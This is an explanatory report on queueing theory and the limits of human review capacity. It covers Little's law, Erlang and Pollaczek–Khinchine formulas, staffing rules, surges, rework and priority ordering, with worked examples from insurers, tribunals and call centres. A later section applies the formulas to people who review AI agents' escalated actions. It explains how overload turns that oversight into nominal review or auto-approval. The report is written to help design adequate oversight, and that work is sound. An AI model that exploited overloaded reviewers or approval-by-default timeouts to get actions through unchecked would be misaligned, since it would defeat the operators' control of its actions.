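# Queueing Theory and the Limits of Human Review Capacity

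## What a review queue is and how it fills

Queueing theory is the mathematical study of waiting lines. It began early in the twentieth century, when the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang modelled the calls coming into the Copenhagen telephone exchange, and people have since applied it to factories, hospitals, road traffic and computer networks. It also applies to any office where people approve, reject or check things one at a time, such as a court registry, a patent office or a team of content moderators. A *review queue* consists of the items waiting for a person's decision and the people who decide them.

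Reviewers can get through only so many items a day, while anyone with an AI system can now produce claims, complaints, papers and code faster than other people can read them. If items keep arriving faster than reviewers can decide them, the insurer, court or platform that runs the queue may end up approving or refusing some by default. Which default applies matters a great deal to the person waiting, and it often depends on rules written long before the queue filled up.

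### The parts of a queue

Suppose an insurer's software pays routine claims and flags doubtful ones, which six people check. An average of 150 flagged claims come in each working day, which is the *arrival rate*, λ. A reviewer needs 16 minutes for a claim, so each finishes 30 in an eight-hour day, which is the *service rate*, μ. The team's *capacity* is the number of reviewers, c, times the service rate, or cμ = 6 × 30 = 180 claims a day. Arrival rate divided by capacity gives the *utilisation*, ρ = 150/180 = 0.83, so the reviewers are busy five-sixths of the time.

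A queue settles down only if utilisation is below 1. At 1 or above, work arrives at least as fast as the team can process it, and waits grow without bound. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) explain this in *Queue & AI*, where they set up a mathematical model of people who check AI output. The team in the example needs the idle sixth of its day because claims arrive unevenly and some take far longer than others. This variation also makes waits lengthen steeply as utilisation approaches 1.

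The *backlog* is the number of claims that have arrived but are still undecided. The *latency* is the time from a claim's arrival to its decision, which is what the claimant notices.

Some claims come back after a decision, as appeals, corrections or resubmissions. This *rework* uses reviewer capacity a second time. If one decided claim in ten returns and takes as long to check as it did the first time (and may return again), the reviewers face 150/(1 − 0.1), or about 167 claims a day, and utilisation rises to 0.93. The workload reaches the team's capacity when one in six returns. If one in five returns, the reviewers face 187.5 claims a day, more than they can decide, even though no additional customers have filed claims. A hasty refusal that leads to an appeal can therefore take more reviewer time than a careful decision would have.

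### Little's law

Now suppose that a storm some weeks ago left 600 claims pending, and that one of the six reviewers has since gone on leave. The remaining five decide 150 claims a day. Another 150 arrive each day, so the backlog hovers around 600. The average latency follows from a rule that the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

backlog = throughput × latency

Throughput is the number of items decided per unit of time. Here, with 600 claims in the queue and a throughput of 150 per working day, 600 = 150 × latency, so a claim waits four working days on average. This calculation doesn't require the arrival time of any particular claim. The team decides claims as fast as they arrive, but the average wait stays at four days because the existing backlog doesn't shrink.

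The rule can be proved by counting the pending claims every day for a long period and adding up the counts, which gives a total in claim-days. Dividing that total by the number of days gives the average backlog, and dividing it by the number of claims gives the average latency. The average backlog therefore equals the average latency multiplied by the average number of claims per day. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives the physical reason, which is that an item counted in the queue is also accumulating waiting time. Because the rule is a theorem, it doesn't need to be tested on data. It describes only what has already happened, however, and Little remarks that its users are in "the measurement business, not the forecasting business".

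The rule holds whatever order the reviewers take claims in, and it holds for each class of claim separately. Suppose the team sorts its claims by urgency (*triage*) and reviews the urgent ones first. If it decides 50 urgent claims a day and has 100 pending, those wait two days on average. The other 500 pending claims, at 100 decisions a day, wait five. Sorting shortens the wait for urgent claims and lengthens it for the rest, but the average over all claims is still four days.

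Little's Law depends on conditions that review offices easily break. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, require that everything that enters eventually leaves, that the backlog is about the same size at the end of the period as at the start, and that the items in it are not, on average, getting older. They illustrate the last condition with a shop that stocks 100 dolls and sells two a week, which suggests that a doll stays for 50 weeks. But one replacement in ten wears a mauve hat that hardly any customer wants, and after five years about half the dolls in stock have mauve hats. A team that keeps putting off its hardest claims has the same problem. Dividing its backlog by its throughput may still give an average wait of four days while some claimants have waited for months.

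### When more arrives than the team can decide

Suppose the sixth reviewer returns, restoring capacity to 180 claims a day, and arrivals rise to 240. The claims now need 64 hours of checking a day and the team has 48, enough for three-quarters of the work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on limiting the load on human reviewers, gives the general constraint that the number of items times the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. The operator has four ways to respond.

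The team can let people wait, in which case the backlog grows by 60 claims a day and reaches 1,200 after 20 working days. If the rise is only a *surge*, a temporary excess of arrivals over capacity, the team may catch up later. A long queue also creates work, because somebody has to keep track of the items in it, and that takes time away from deciding them. Little describes a test of a computer server whose response time rose slowly until the load reached about 18 requests a second, then rose sharply. He attributes the sharp rise to long queues slowing the machine.

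It can add reviewers. Two more would exactly match the arrivals, and a third would give some slack. Whether this lasts depends on how arrivals grow. Naito assumes that the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring adds a fixed number of people, or none. If the load grows 30% a year, doubling a team of constant size postpones overload by only 2.6 years. But if capacity can grow by as large a percentage as the load, for instance because AI tools keep speeding up the reviewers, the team never becomes overloaded. Naito calls this limit on capacity growth an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions.

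The team can spend less time on each item. At 12 minutes a claim instead of 16, six people could handle 240 claims a day, and the cut might do little harm if the 16 minutes included some slack. At 960 claims a day, each would get three minutes. As the time shrinks, there comes a point where the reviewer can no longer notice anything that would change the decision. This is *nominal review*, which takes place on paper but is too brief to alter the outcome.

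Finally, it can decide some items without any review, 60 a day in this case. The *default outcome* is what happens to an item that no person has looked at. If the insurer pays such claims, the default is *auto-approval*, and if it refuses them, the default is *auto-denial*. An operator may choose the default openly, for example by setting an *escalation threshold*, the estimated risk above which software passes a claim to a person instead of deciding it. It may also end up with a default by doing nothing, if claims still undecided at a deadline are treated as refused.

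Operators can also limit arrivals through fees, caps, eligibility rules or closure, together called *admission control*. This reduces the reviewers' workload but keeps out some people with good claims.

Nominal review and a default outcome can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, includes the case of a manager who sees job candidates' answers alongside red, amber or green scores from software. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. In a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff that the ICO cites, 37% automated rejections entirely.

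The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (GDPR is the data protection law, ADM automated decision-making), sets out when a person's involvement counts. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, have enough training to understand the system's limits, and look at the relevant facts before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions in between go unchecked.

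Nominal review is the harder of the two to detect from outside, because the records show a human decision each time. It is also harder to predict which outcome it will favour, because a default outcome follows from a rule that people can read, while a hurried reviewer tends towards whichever answer takes the least work. For the hiring manager, that was rejection. Patent examiners seem to lean towards approval. Naito cites evidence that when a promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and the patents are less valid on average.

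### Where AI enters

AI can enter a review queue in three places, and each one changes a different quantity.

Arrivals are the most visible part of a review queue. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand for a public service to AI. In 60% of the cases people sent more requests, in 90% the requests became longer or more complex, and in half both happened. In terms of the insurance example, more requests raise the arrival rate and longer ones lower the service rate. Either raises utilisation, but a cap on the number of requests per person does little about a claimant who files one very long request. In the German social courts, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

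Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes between workers and employers, used to receive a little over 30,000 matters a year. It received about 40,000 in 2023–24 and 44,000 in 2024–25, and its president, Adam Hatcher, expected between 50,000 and 55,000 for 2025–26. He said performance had "started to slip" despite efforts to increase capacity, and he regards AI tools as the only reasonable explanation for the increase in matters. Tomlinson and Meers (2026) quote his speech in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* but write that it is not yet clear whether or to what extent AI is responsible. The cause is also uncertain for Employment Tribunal claims, which rose 39% in a year while the backlog of individual claims grew by 55%, to 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Judges point to AI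 there too. Whatever the cause, we would expect the backlog to grow faster than arrivals in a queue with little spare capacity.

AI can also summarise files or sort the pile for the reviewer, with the aim of raising the service rate. Governments introduced such tools in a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly to handle a single step of the process. The hiring software in the ICO's case is another example, and it shows the risk that a tool saves time partly by steering the reviewer away from the people it scores low.

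People may also review the AI's own output. For example, an engineer has to approve a program change written by a coding assistant, or an agent checks an AI-drafted reply to a customer before it goes out. Here the operator creates its own arrivals, and errors the reviewer misses come back later as rework. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the busier these reviewers are, the more drafts it is rational for them to pass unchecked, so review drifts towards auto-approval.

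All three can occur in one file. For example, a patient asks a chatbot to write an appeal, the insurer's software summarises it, and a second program recommends a refusal for the reviewer to confirm.

### What the evidence can show

Several of the best documented queue failures did not involve generative AI. The backlogs in US immigration and Medicare appeals built up before people had chatbots to write for them, and the patent examiners were short of time for reasons unrelated to AI. The arithmetic of arrivals and capacity still applies to AI-written items, because it doesn't depend on who writes them. The evidence on how reviewers behave may apply less well, since AI-written text is fluent whether or not it is accurate, and people tend to believe text that reads easily.

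Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. Theory shows what must follow if its assumptions hold, such as that a queue with utilisation above 1 cannot reach a steady state, but those assumptions include how a tired reviewer behaves. Measurements from working queues record how fast people decide and how that changes with load, though busy days also differ from quiet ones in other ways. In an experiment, researchers set the load themselves and can attribute a difference to it, but the participants may be volunteers on a simplified task. A natural experiment uses a rule or accident that changed reviewers' time for reasons unrelated to the items in front of them. It can show cause under real conditions, provided nothing else changed at the same time. When a promotion changes an examiner's time, for example, the examiner's experience or ambition may have changed as well.

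Case reports show that something can happen, and roughly in what order, but not how often. Schmitz and colleagues started from 2,288 candidate services and kept only those where someone had publicly blamed AI, so they probably missed many cases. They also say that the collection cannot establish cause, and in some of their services volume began to rise before ChatGPT's release.

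## Waiting time in a stable queue: the formulas

The insurer's six reviewers can decide 180 claims a day and receive 150, but claims still wait. Several may come in within a few minutes while everyone is busy, and an hour later two reviewers may have nothing to do. Reviewers can't use that idle time to decide claims that haven't arrived yet. Queueing theory gives the average wait that results, as long as utilisation stays below 1.

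### One reviewer

The simplest model has one reviewer who takes items in the order they come. Items arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, a pattern known as a Poisson process. Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. Textbooks call this the M/M/1 queue. Each M stands for "memoryless": however long the current review has lasted, the time it still needs is the same on average as at the start. The 1 is the number of reviewers. The average wait before a review begins is

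wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × mean review time

Once a queue has settled down, it grows from three items to four as often as it shrinks from four to three, and the same holds for every other pair of neighbouring sizes. It grows at rate λ and shrinks at rate μ, so four items are present ρ = λ/μ times as often as three. The probabilities therefore fall by the factor ρ at each step, which makes the average number of items ρ/(1 − ρ). A new arrival finds that many items ahead of it on average. Each takes one mean review time on average, even the one already under review, because review times are memoryless. The mean wait is therefore ρ/(1 − ρ) mean review times.

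Suppose a review takes five minutes on average. The average wait is then 20 minutes at 80% utilisation, 45 at 90%, 95 at 95% and 495 at 99%. If a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time receives 10% more items, utilisation rises to 99% and the average wait grows elevenfold, to more than eight hours.

Individual waits vary widely around these averages, so the average is a poor guide for an item with a deadline. At 90% utilisation, one item in ten goes straight to the reviewer and half wait less than 30 minutes, but about one in eight waits more than 100 minutes.

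### Uneven cases and uneven arrivals

Real review times rarely follow an exponential distribution. Felix Pollaczek published a formula in 1930 that covers any distribution, and Aleksandr Khinchin restated it in terms of probability two years later. For one reviewer and random arrivals,

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c_s²)/2 × mean review time

Here c_s is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their mean, so it measures how much cases differ in length. Exponential times have c_s = 1, which gives the M/M/1 result again. If every review took exactly five minutes, c_s would be 0 and the wait at 90% utilisation would halve to 22.5 minutes. The remaining wait comes from random arrivals, so standardising reviews cannot remove it.

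A few very long cases lengthen the average wait. Suppose 19 claims in 20 take three minutes and the other takes 43. The mean is still five minutes and utilisation is still 90%, but c_s² is now about 3 and the average wait is 91 minutes instead of 45. The long claims are 5% of the total but take 43% of the reviewer's working time. A claim that arrives while the reviewer is busy therefore has a 43% chance of arriving during a long one, while other claims are also queueing behind it.

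The effect on waiting time depends on which reviews get shorter. If the reviewer saves 20 minutes on each long case, the average wait drops to 11 minutes. Saving the same total time on the short cases, about a minute each, reduces it only to 31 minutes. A tool that speeds up only the easy claims will therefore shorten waits less than expected from the minutes saved.

John Kingman extended the idea to irregular arrivals in 1961, with an approximation that works best when the reviewer is nearly always busy:

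wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × mean review time

The new term, c_a, is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by the average gap. Random independent arrivals have c_a = 1. If items arrive in bursts and c_a is 2, the 45-minute wait rises to about 112 minutes for the same volume of work. The formula multiplies utilisation, variability and review time, so a burst or a run of hard cases adds the most waiting time for a team near full utilisation.

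### Several reviewers sharing a queue

With c identical reviewers and one shared queue, the model is called M/M/c. Erlang worked out the probability that an arriving item finds everyone busy, now known as the Erlang C formula. Writing R for λ/μ, the *offered load*, it is

P(wait) = (Rᶜ/c!) / [(1 − ρ) × (1 + R + R²/2! + … + Rᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!) + Rᶜ/c!]

and the average wait is

wait = P(wait) / (cμ − λ)

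The denominator is the team's spare capacity, the rate at which a busy team gets ahead of new arrivals.

When ten reviewers share one queue at 90% utilisation, with five-minute reviews, an item waits about 3.3 minutes on average. If the same ten reviewers each have a separate queue with a tenth of the items, the average wait is 45 minutes. As van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017) explain in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, separate queues let one reviewer sit idle while items wait at another's desk, which cannot happen with a shared queue. An office that assigns each case to a named person on arrival is running separate queues, even if everyone sits in the same room.

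| Utilisation | Average wait, ten separate queues | Average wait, one shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 95% | 95 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| 99% | 495 minutes | 48 minutes |

Sharing a queue cuts the wait at every level of utilisation, but a shared queue is just as exposed to growth in demand as separate ones. When arrivals rise by 10% from 90% utilisation, its average wait rises more than fourteenfold. An operator who responds to short waits by cutting staff until the team is nearly always busy loses the protection against long waits that sharing provided.

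Claims wait about nine minutes for the insurer's six reviewers, who take 16 minutes a claim and are 83% utilised. When one decided claim in ten comes back as rework, utilisation rises to 93% and the wait triples to 29 minutes. The wait is longer still if review times vary greatly between claims. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003), a review of call-centre research, gives an approximation for teams that multiplies the shared-queue wait by the variability factor from the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula.

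Their review also plots measured average waiting time against utilisation for 3,867 hours of operation at a fairly small call centre in 1999. Single hours scatter widely, but averages of neighbouring points rise with utilisation much as the formula predicts.

### How much slack a team needs

The offered load R is the number of reviewers the work would keep busy on average if there were always enough of them. A team of exactly R people would have no slack. The number of items needing attention at any moment varies around R with a standard deviation of about √R, so the extra staff should also grow with √R:

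staff = R + β√R

β reflects how much the operator cares about waiting. Erlang reported that the Copenhagen Telephone Company had used square-root rules since 1913, and Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt showed in 1981 why they work. As the load grows under this rule, the probability of waiting approaches a value between 0 and 1 that depends only on β. If the team is scaled any other way, the probability approaches 0 or 1.

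Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues simulate three staffing rules as the load grows from 10 to 100. A fixed margin of spare staff leaves most jobs waiting. A margin proportional to the load leaves many servers idle. Under the square-root rule, only some jobs wait, and their waits are short.

Gans and colleagues work through a case with an offered load of 400. If an hour of a caller's waiting costs ten times as much as an hour of an agent's time, the best β is about 1.68. The centre then needs 1.68 × √400, or about 34, extra agents, and its 434 agents are busy 92% of the time. By Halfin and Whitt's formula, about 6% of callers have to wait.

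The same β gives much lower utilisation in a small team. A load of 100 needs 117 people, who are busy 85% of the time. A load of 25 needs 34 people, at 74%, and a load of 4 needs eight, at 50%. If an operator splits a load of 400 among 100 specialist teams with a load of 4 each, the total staff rises from 434 to 800. Specialists may well be faster or more accurate than generalists, but they have to be much better to justify that many extra people. If managers set the same utilisation target for every team, the smallest teams, such as a unit for a rare language or an unusual kind of claim, will therefore have the longest waits.

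Operators keep very different amounts of slack. Gans and colleagues describe a catalogue retailer whose 95 or so agents were busy about 65% of the time and answered calls in one second on average, because losing a call meant losing a sale. Teams that answer e-mail often work at close to 100%, and nearly every message waits. Most review queues are more like the e-mail teams, since a waiting file does the office little harm and most of the burden falls on the person waiting.

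### Staffing for AI agents' escalations

The same formulas apply to people who supervise AI agents, programs that act through tools such as a company's purchasing system. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes software that checks each action an agent attempts and either allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. Besanson treats the escalations as an M/M/c queue and uses Erlang C to find the expected wait. Because that wait grows steeply with utilisation, an operator has to choose the escalation threshold and the number of reviewers together.

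Besanson adds a limit that call centres don't need, the *reversibility window*, which is the time during which someone can still undo an action before the losses grow. If the expected wait is longer than this window, a reviewer will typically reach the escalation too late, even though the queue is stable.

In Besanson's main example, the software holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves, refuses or changes it, and refuses the order if no decision arrives within 600 seconds. A simulation of the purchasing task has two operators, an average review time of six minutes and utilisation of about 42%. Erlang C gives an average wait of about 77 seconds, well under the 600-second limit, but the review also has to finish within that limit. With exponential review times, about a quarter of the escalations would reach the limit without a decision, although the operators are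 idle more than half the time. Comparing the average wait with the limit, as Besanson does, is therefore too lenient a test. An operator should check what share of items gets a decision in time.

For a queue whose utilisation reaches 1, Besanson gives four possible responses:

- adding operators;
- changing the rule that triggers an escalation;
- turning the escalation into a hard block, so that the software refuses that kind of action and nobody has to review it;
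- denying by default whatever no one can review within the window.

The advice on the trigger rule is confusing because Besanson says that "tightening" it both increases escalations and remedies overload. The rule relieves the queue only if it sends fewer actions to people, and the actions it no longer sends then go ahead without review unless something else stops them.

Besanson argues that the system must declare denial as its default in advance, because approval by default would switch off human oversight whenever the operators were overloaded. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and Besanson regards approval by default as the opposite of this requirement. The argument is strongest when a wrong action does lasting harm and a delayed one does little. Default denial is harder to defend when the delay itself causes harm, as with an agent that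 orders urgent medical supplies.

Besanson also suggests that when the queue is saturated, an agent that knows the rules, and so triggers half as many escalations, helps more than extra staff. The formula gives a smaller difference than this suggests. For two operators at 90% utilisation with six-minute reviews, halving the escalations cuts the average wait from about 26 minutes to 1.5, and hiring a third operator cuts it to 1.8. The main advantage of the better agent is saving the third operator's salary. All of these results are calculated, since no human operators took part in the study.

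### Where the assumptions fail

According to Gans and colleagues, Erlang C assumes that arrival and service rates are constant, calls arrive at random, service times are exponential and independent of everything else, and nobody gives up or calls back. Call centres adopted the formula mainly because it is easy to use. Review work violates several of these assumptions, and the resulting errors are mostly underestimates of the wait.

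Assuming independent arrivals works fairly well for telephone callers, who mostly don't know about each other, but poorly for a single user or agent that can file ten items at once. If the lone reviewer at 90% utilisation receives the same number of items in batches of ten, the average wait rises from 45 minutes to 270. The arrival rate may also depend on earlier events. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams that mix AI agents and developers, ties escalations to the amount of work the agents complete and raises the escalation rate as technical debt (flaws and shortcuts in the code that make later work harder) builds up. If hurried reviews let more debt through, they add to the next month's queue.

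The formulas apply only if arrival and review rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. For one reviewer, this takes on the order of 1/(1 − √ρ)² review times. With five-minute reviews, that is about four working days at 90% utilisation and more than 400 at 99%. Demand will have changed long before 400 days pass, so the 495-minute wait at 99% is the level the queue would approach if rates stayed constant, not a forecast for next week.

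The assumption about reviewers' speed matters more. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), another model of tasks that an AI system passes to human experts, also uses exponential review times with a fixed mean. The exponential shape matters little because Kingman's formula can correct for it. The fixed mean is a more serious problem because people change pace as the queue grows. If they hurry, the queue may settle where the formula predicts endless growth, and a manager who watches only waiting times will not notice that the reviewers are checking less thoroughly.

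Reviewers also can't work at full speed all day. Gans and colleagues describe a centre where agents are busy for 95% of their time on the phones, but each spends only half the working day taking calls. The insurer's capacity of 180 claims a day depends on eight hours of checking per person. If reviewers can manage only six, capacity falls to 135, below the 150 claims that arrive each day, and the queue is unstable.

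The least realistic condition is that no one gives up waiting. A standard extension, Erlang A, allows callers to hang up but assumes they never call back, so each one who leaves shortens the wait for the rest. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) compares Erlang A with a model in which congestion causes more congestion, using call centres for SNAP, the US food benefit programme. Depending on the centre and the target, Erlang A recommended up to 84% fewer staff than that model.

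A claimant waiting for review may stop answering letters, accept a lower offer or drop the case. If enough claimants do this, the queue is stable no matter how far arrivals exceed capacity. For example, if 240 claims arrive each day and the team can decide 180, the backlog stops growing when 60 claimants a day give up. The average wait then holds steady, but the insurer has in effect denied a quarter of its claims without reviewing them. When an AI agent's actions need review, the operator sets how long they can wait by choosing a timeout, and the rule attached to the timeout determines whether an unreviewed action goes ahead.

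## Overload and surges: how a backlog grows and how it is cleared

The waiting-time formulas work only while utilisation stays below 1. Above that point, the excess of arrivals over capacity matters far more than random variation, and a simpler calculation will do. The *fluid approximation* treats items as a liquid that flows in at one rate and drains at another:

backlog tomorrow = backlog today + arrivals − capacity

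The backlog stops at zero, since a team cannot decide items that haven't arrived.

The fluid approximation ignores randomness, so it is crude near capacity and improves as the overload grows. *Efficiency-Driven Heavy-Traffic Approximations for Many-Server Queues with Abandonments* (Whitt, 2004) compares it with exact results for a call centre with 100 agents, where callers will wait an average of five minutes before hanging up. When arrivals exceed capacity by 2%, the approximation predicts that 2% of callers hang up, but the exact figure is 5%. When arrivals exceed capacity by 10%, the prediction is 9% and the exact figure is 10%. *On the accuracy of fluid models for capacity sizing in queueing systems* (Bassamboo and Randhawa) proves that in overload the error in the average queue length doesn't grow with the arrival rate, so in a large operation the error is small compared with the queue.

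### A ten-day surge

A team of 100 reviewers, each deciding ten items a day, has a capacity of 1,000. It normally receives 900. For ten working days 1,500 arrive, so the backlog grows by 500 a day and reaches 5,000. Arrivals then return to 900, but the team gains only 100 items a day on the backlog and needs 50 more days to clear it. If normal arrivals are 950, clearing takes 100 days. In general,

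days to clear = backlog / (capacity − normal arrivals)

The busier team looks more efficient in an ordinary month and takes twice as long to recover.

If the team takes the oldest items first, someone who files on the last day of the surge waits five days, and someone who files three weeks later still waits three and a half days, even though arrivals are back to normal. About 60,000 items pass through before the backlog is gone, and they wait two and a half days on average. A surge that lasts twice as long leaves twice the backlog, which takes twice as long to clear, so the total waiting time is four times as great.

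The same arithmetic gives the *congestion cost* of a review, the harm that extra review time does by delaying everything behind it. One more item at the start of the surge uses a thousandth of a day of the team's capacity. It delays each of the next 60,000 items by that much, adding 60 days of waiting in total. An extra item that arrives the day before the backlog clears adds about one day.

### Rework and hurried decisions

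Rework uses up the slack that the team needs for recovery. If 10% of decisions come back each time, the 900 new items a day require 1,000 decisions, which is all the team can make, so the backlog never clears. Even a 5% return rate lengthens the recovery from 50 days to 110, because the surge leaves 5,500 items instead of 5,000 and the team reduces the backlog by only 50 a day.

Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar (2014), in *When to Use Speedup*, analysed what happens when staff work faster under heavy load. In their fluid model, a share p of customers needs service again after a delay. At a constant pace, the queue stays bounded only if the number of servers exceeds λ/((1 − p)μ), so the team's capacity for new items is (1 − p) times the number of decisions it can make. Staff in the model can also work faster whenever the number of customers passes a threshold, but this raises p.

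With a 5% return rate, the 100 reviewers settle 950 of their 1,000 daily decisions for good. If they spend a fifth less time on each review, they make 1,250 decisions a day. But if more than 24% of those come back, they settle fewer than 950, so the faster pace reduces their real capacity.

The damage can be invisible at first because returns take time to arrive. Suppose the team starts hurrying when it has a backlog of 5,000, and 30% of hurried decisions come back a month later. The team decides 1,250 items a day and receives 950, including 50 returns from earlier decisions, so it clears the backlog in under 17 days. By then it has made about 20,800 hurried decisions, and about 6,250 of them will return. That is about 5,200 more than would have returned at the normal pace, and slightly more than the backlog the team cleared. Chan and colleagues point out that managers may be unable to see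 this load building because nobody knows in advance which customers will be back.

Hurrying sometimes helps, and in some of their cases the system would be unstable without it. In other cases the system has two steady states. Below the threshold, staff work at the normal pace, few customers return and the queue stays short. If a random burst pushes the queue over the threshold, staff hurry, more customers return, and the returns keep the queue above the threshold. In their simulations the system switched at random between the two states. A manager who arrives during the congested state sees the long queue as a reason to keep staff working fast, although returning to the normal pace would shorten it. How common this is in review offices depends on how steeply the return rate rises with speed, which has to be measured.

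### When people give up

A queue can settle down at any load because waiting people also leave. Garnett, Mandelbaum and Reiman (2002), in *Designing a Call Center with Impatient Customers*, analysed this with the Erlang A model, in which each caller has a random amount of patience and hangs up when it runs out. In their example, 50 agents receive 48 one-minute calls a minute. If nobody hangs up, callers wait 20.8 seconds on average. If callers have an average patience of two minutes, 3.1% of them hang up and the average wait falls to 3.6 seconds. Cutting arrivals by 3% with no hang-ups would reduce the wait only to about nine seconds, because people hang up when the queue is long, which is when their leaving shortens waits most.

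For a large team in overload, Whitt derives three simple approximations:

share who give up = (ρ − 1)/ρ

backlog = (arrivals − capacity) × average patience

wait of those who are served = ln(ρ) × average patience

The backlog formula comes from setting the number of people who give up each day equal to the number of arrivals beyond capacity. Suppose that 1,500 items a day arrived indefinitely and that people were willing to wait an average of 20 working days before dropping their case. A third would give up, the backlog would settle at 10,000, and those who got a decision would wait about eight days. If people were twice as patient, the backlog and the wait would double, but a third would still give up. That share depends only on the ratio of arrivals to capacity, and Whitt notes that its formula is the only one of the three that generally holds when patience doesn't follow an exponential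 distribution.

A temporary surge also looks milder than it was when people give up waiting. If people are willing to wait 20 days on average, the ten-day surge leaves a backlog of about 3,900 instead of 5,000, and the team clears it in 22 days instead of 50. By then, about 2,800 people have dropped out. The average time to a decision leaves them out, and Garnett and colleagues warn that measuring only the customers who reach service gives an "unjustly optimistic" result. A benefits office that wants to know how many people lost their claims because of the surge has to count those 2,800 as well as its refusals.

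When an item takes effect unless a reviewer stops it, a long wait works as an approval. For example, a post that someone has complained about stays online until a reviewer looks at the complaint.

### What an operator can change during a surge

In the table, each measure starts on the first day of the ten-day surge and continues until the backlog is gone. The table leaves out rework and people who give up waiting.

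| Measure | Backlog after ten days | Further days to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 50 |
| 10% overtime | 4,000 | 20 |
| 30 reserve reviewers | 2,000 | 5 |
| Reviews a fifth shorter | 2,500 | 7 |
| Cap of 1,200 new items a day | 2,000 | 20 |
| Software decides one item in five | 2,000 | 7 |
| Urgent items or newest items first | 5,000 | 50 |

Overtime that adds only a tenth to capacity shortens the recovery a great deal because it doubles the team's slack, from 100 items a day to 200. Reserve staff also shorten the recovery by adding slack. If the operator can forecast the surge and wants no more people to wait than usual, Garnett and colleagues suggest keeping the team's normal β in the square-root staffing rule. With β at about 1.05, a surge of 1,500 items a day requires 163 reviewers, 63 more than the team has. Reserve staff must already know the work, because training them during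 a surge takes experienced reviewers off the queue.

Shorter reviews do well in the table only because the table leaves out rework. At a 30% return rate, a second backlog would follow the seven-day recovery.

The cap turns away 3,000 items. If the people who filed them file again after the surge, the backlog has only moved outside the office, and the office no longer knows how long they have been waiting. Yom-Tov and Chan, in *Balancing admission control, speedup, and waiting in service systems*, treat turning people away, working faster and letting people wait as alternatives that each have drawbacks. In a hospital, turning people away can mean sending patients to another facility where treatment takes longer or suits them less well. A fee also reduces arrivals, but it favours people who can afford it, while a daily cap favours whoever files earliest in the day, which may well be an automated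 filer.

Automatic pre-screening, for example through a higher escalation threshold, leaves more items to software. The figures in the table assume that these items would have taken reviewers as long as any others, but software usually takes the easy ones. If the easiest fifth of items accounts for only a tenth of the reviewers' time, the backlog reaches the equivalent of 3,500 average items and takes 18 days to clear. The software's mistakes also add work for reviewers. If it refuses all 300 items it takes on each day of the surge and 30% of the people refused appeal, 90 items a day return to the reviewers.

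### Priorities and order

The order of review doesn't affect the hours of work in the backlog, but it does determine who waits. Under the classical *cμ rule*, the reviewer always takes the waiting item with the highest c × μ, where c is the cost of delaying the item for one day (elsewhere in this report, c is the number of reviewers) and μ is the rate at which a reviewer finishes items of that kind. Suppose a complex claim takes an hour to review and each day of delay costs the claimant £30, while a simple claim takes ten minutes and each day of delay costs £10. An hour spent on one complex claim ends delay costs of £30 a day, and an hour spent on six simple ones ends £60 a day, so the simple claims should go first, even though each one is less urgent.

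Buyukkoc, Varaiya and Walrand (1985), in *The cμ Rule Revisited*, prove this in under two pages. If a schedule has the reviewer work on an item with a lower cμ while one with a higher cμ waits, swapping the two saves the higher cμ and adds the lower one for every period between their slots, so the original schedule cannot have been the best. The proof makes no assumption about how items arrive, so the rule also holds in a surge. It does assume that a reviewer can set an item aside unfinished and that the time already spent on an item doesn't help predict how much longer it will take.

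Under such a rule, items in the lowest class do nearly all the waiting once the team is close to capacity, a long-established result that *An asymptotic optimality result for the multiclass queue with finite buffers* (2014) restates. This can be worthwhile. If a fifth of the items in the ten-day surge are urgent, they hardly wait, and the last routine item of the surge waits 6.1 days instead of five. But if four-fifths are labeled urgent, 1,200 urgent items arrive each day, more than the team can decide, and routine items get no attention until well after the surge ends.

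In *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954), Cobham gave a formula for the average wait in each priority class and observed that an item can move backwards in line as more important ones arrive. A year later Cobham withdrew the claim that the formula held for a permanently saturated system. In such a system the lowest classes may never reach a reviewer, so whoever sets the priorities also decides which items get the default outcome.

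The basic rule treats each day of delay as equally costly, but a claimant's tenth week without income is probably worse than the first. *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs* (Van Mieghem, 1994) lets the daily cost rise with an item's age. The reviewer multiplies the current daily cost of the oldest item in each class by μ and takes the item with the highest result. Van Mieghem proves that this generalised rule is close to optimal for a team working near capacity. Within a class, oldest-first is the best order if the daily cost never falls with age and reviewers can't tell in advance which items will be quick.

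Some teams switch to newest-first during a backlog so that current items get prompt answers. In the ten-day surge, items filed after it ends would be reviewed immediately, but the 5,000 leftover items would wait an average of 30 days, and some would wait almost 60. Oldest-first spreads the same total waiting time over 60,000 items, and no item waits more than five days. Newest-first makes sense where most of the harm from delay comes early, for example when a reviewer can stop a post from spreading in its first hours but can do little a week later.

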